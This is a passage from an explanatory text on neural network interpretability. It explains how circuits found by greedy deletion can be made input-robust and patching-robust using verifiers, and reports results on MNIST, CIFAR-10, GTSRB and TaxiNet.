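The automated discovery method of Conmy and colleagues (2023) also removes components one at a time, as long as each removal has little effect on the output. Adolfi and colleagues argue that the method is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, and that this helps to explain why its circuits can contain superfluous parts and fail on new inputs. They also think the complexity gap partly explains "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on a dataset but not elsewhere. The gap does explain why a global guarantee is harder to obtain,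 but an illusion can occur even when the problem is easy, if the dataset misses the relevant cases. In the lending network, for example, the circuit {r} fails on only two inputs, which we can find by hand.

### Guarantees around known inputs

Between a finite dataset and the set of all inputs, there is a middle option, which is to require a circuit to match the network throughout a small region around each known input. Hadad and colleagues call a circuit input-robust if

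∀z in Z: ‖f_C(z) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ.

Here Z is the union of the regions, f_G and f_C are the numerical outputs of the network and the circuit, and δ is the permitted difference. The removed units have fixed values, such as 0.

Suppose the features of the lending network can take any value between 0 and 1, and we compare the value of r − h before the threshold. For the applicant (1,1,1,1), the circuit {r} matches the network exactly as long as no feature changes by more than 1/2, because h stays at 0. The circuit also matches at (1,0,1,1), so testing the two points alone would not reveal any difference between them. But lowering the salary feature of this second applicant by any amount ε raises h to ε, so the circuit is within the tolerance near this applicant only if the region's radius is at most δ.

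A region contains infinitely many inputs, so the check must hold for all of them, just as the global check must hold for every possible input. Hadad and colleagues combine the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. The verifier searches only small changes to known inputs, which is more manageable than searching the whole input space.

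They also define patching-robust circuits. Such a circuit runs on a known input, while the removed units can take any values they would have when the full network runs on an input from a given region. The circuit's output must stay within the tolerance for all these values, so there is no need to choose a fixed replacement such as zero or the mean.

Their experiments use image classifiers for handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and a network for TaxiNet, a real-world dataset that earlier verification studies also used. The MNIST circuits consist of individual units. The others consist of convolutional filters, which are groups of units that detect the same pattern across an image. For each dataset, they computed one circuit for each of 100 batches of inputs. The table compares two versions of greedy deletion, one that tests each removal on sampled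 inputs and one that uses the verifier. Removing a part means setting it to 0.

| Dataset | Size, sampled | Robust circuits, sampled | Time, sampled | Size, verified | Time, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 15.8 | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 19.2 | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 29.6 | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 6.8 | 180 s |

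All the verified circuits are robust, as the method requires. Most of the sampled circuits are not, even though the verified ones are only 2–26% larger on average. The main drawback of the verified method is that it takes thousands of times as long.

The results for patching are similar. When the removed parts could take any value from the region, 38–58% of the circuits found with zero-ablation were robust, as were 33–63% of those found with mean-ablation. Neither ablation method was better on all four datasets. The verified circuits were about as large as the others, and on MNIST they were smaller (17.0 units, compared with 20.0 for zero-ablation and 19.2 for mean-ablation). The average time ranged from about 3 minutes for TaxiNet to 90 minutes for CIFAR-10.

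These guarantees can also make greedy deletion more reliable. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass finds a subset-minimal circuit if three conditions hold. The circuit must be input-robust and patching-robust, the region for patching must contain the region for inputs, and any mixture of unit values from different inputs must occur for some input. Under these conditions, adding units never breaks a valid circuit. The third condition is demanding because units that depend on the same features often vary together. Duplicate units violate it if their values vary, since their values always match each other.

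If adding units never breaks a circuit, smallest circuits are also smallest hitting sets, as smallest sufficient reasons are. Here, a hitting set contains at least one unit from every blocking set, which is a group of units that no valid circuit can leave out entirely. Hadad and colleagues collected blocking sets with up to three members and computed a smallest hitting set for them. No valid circuit can be smaller than this hitting set. In some runs, greedy deletion found a circuit of the same size, which proves that the circuit was a smallest one.

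Binary search was the fastest method but gave larger circuits. Greedy deletion took longer and gave smaller ones, and the hitting-set method was the slowest. All three need many calls to the verifier, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models. The networks in their experiments came from verification benchmarks, and average circuit sizes ranged from 5 to 66 parts. Each guarantee covers only the regions around one batch of inputs, so a circuit that passes can still be wrong elsewhere.
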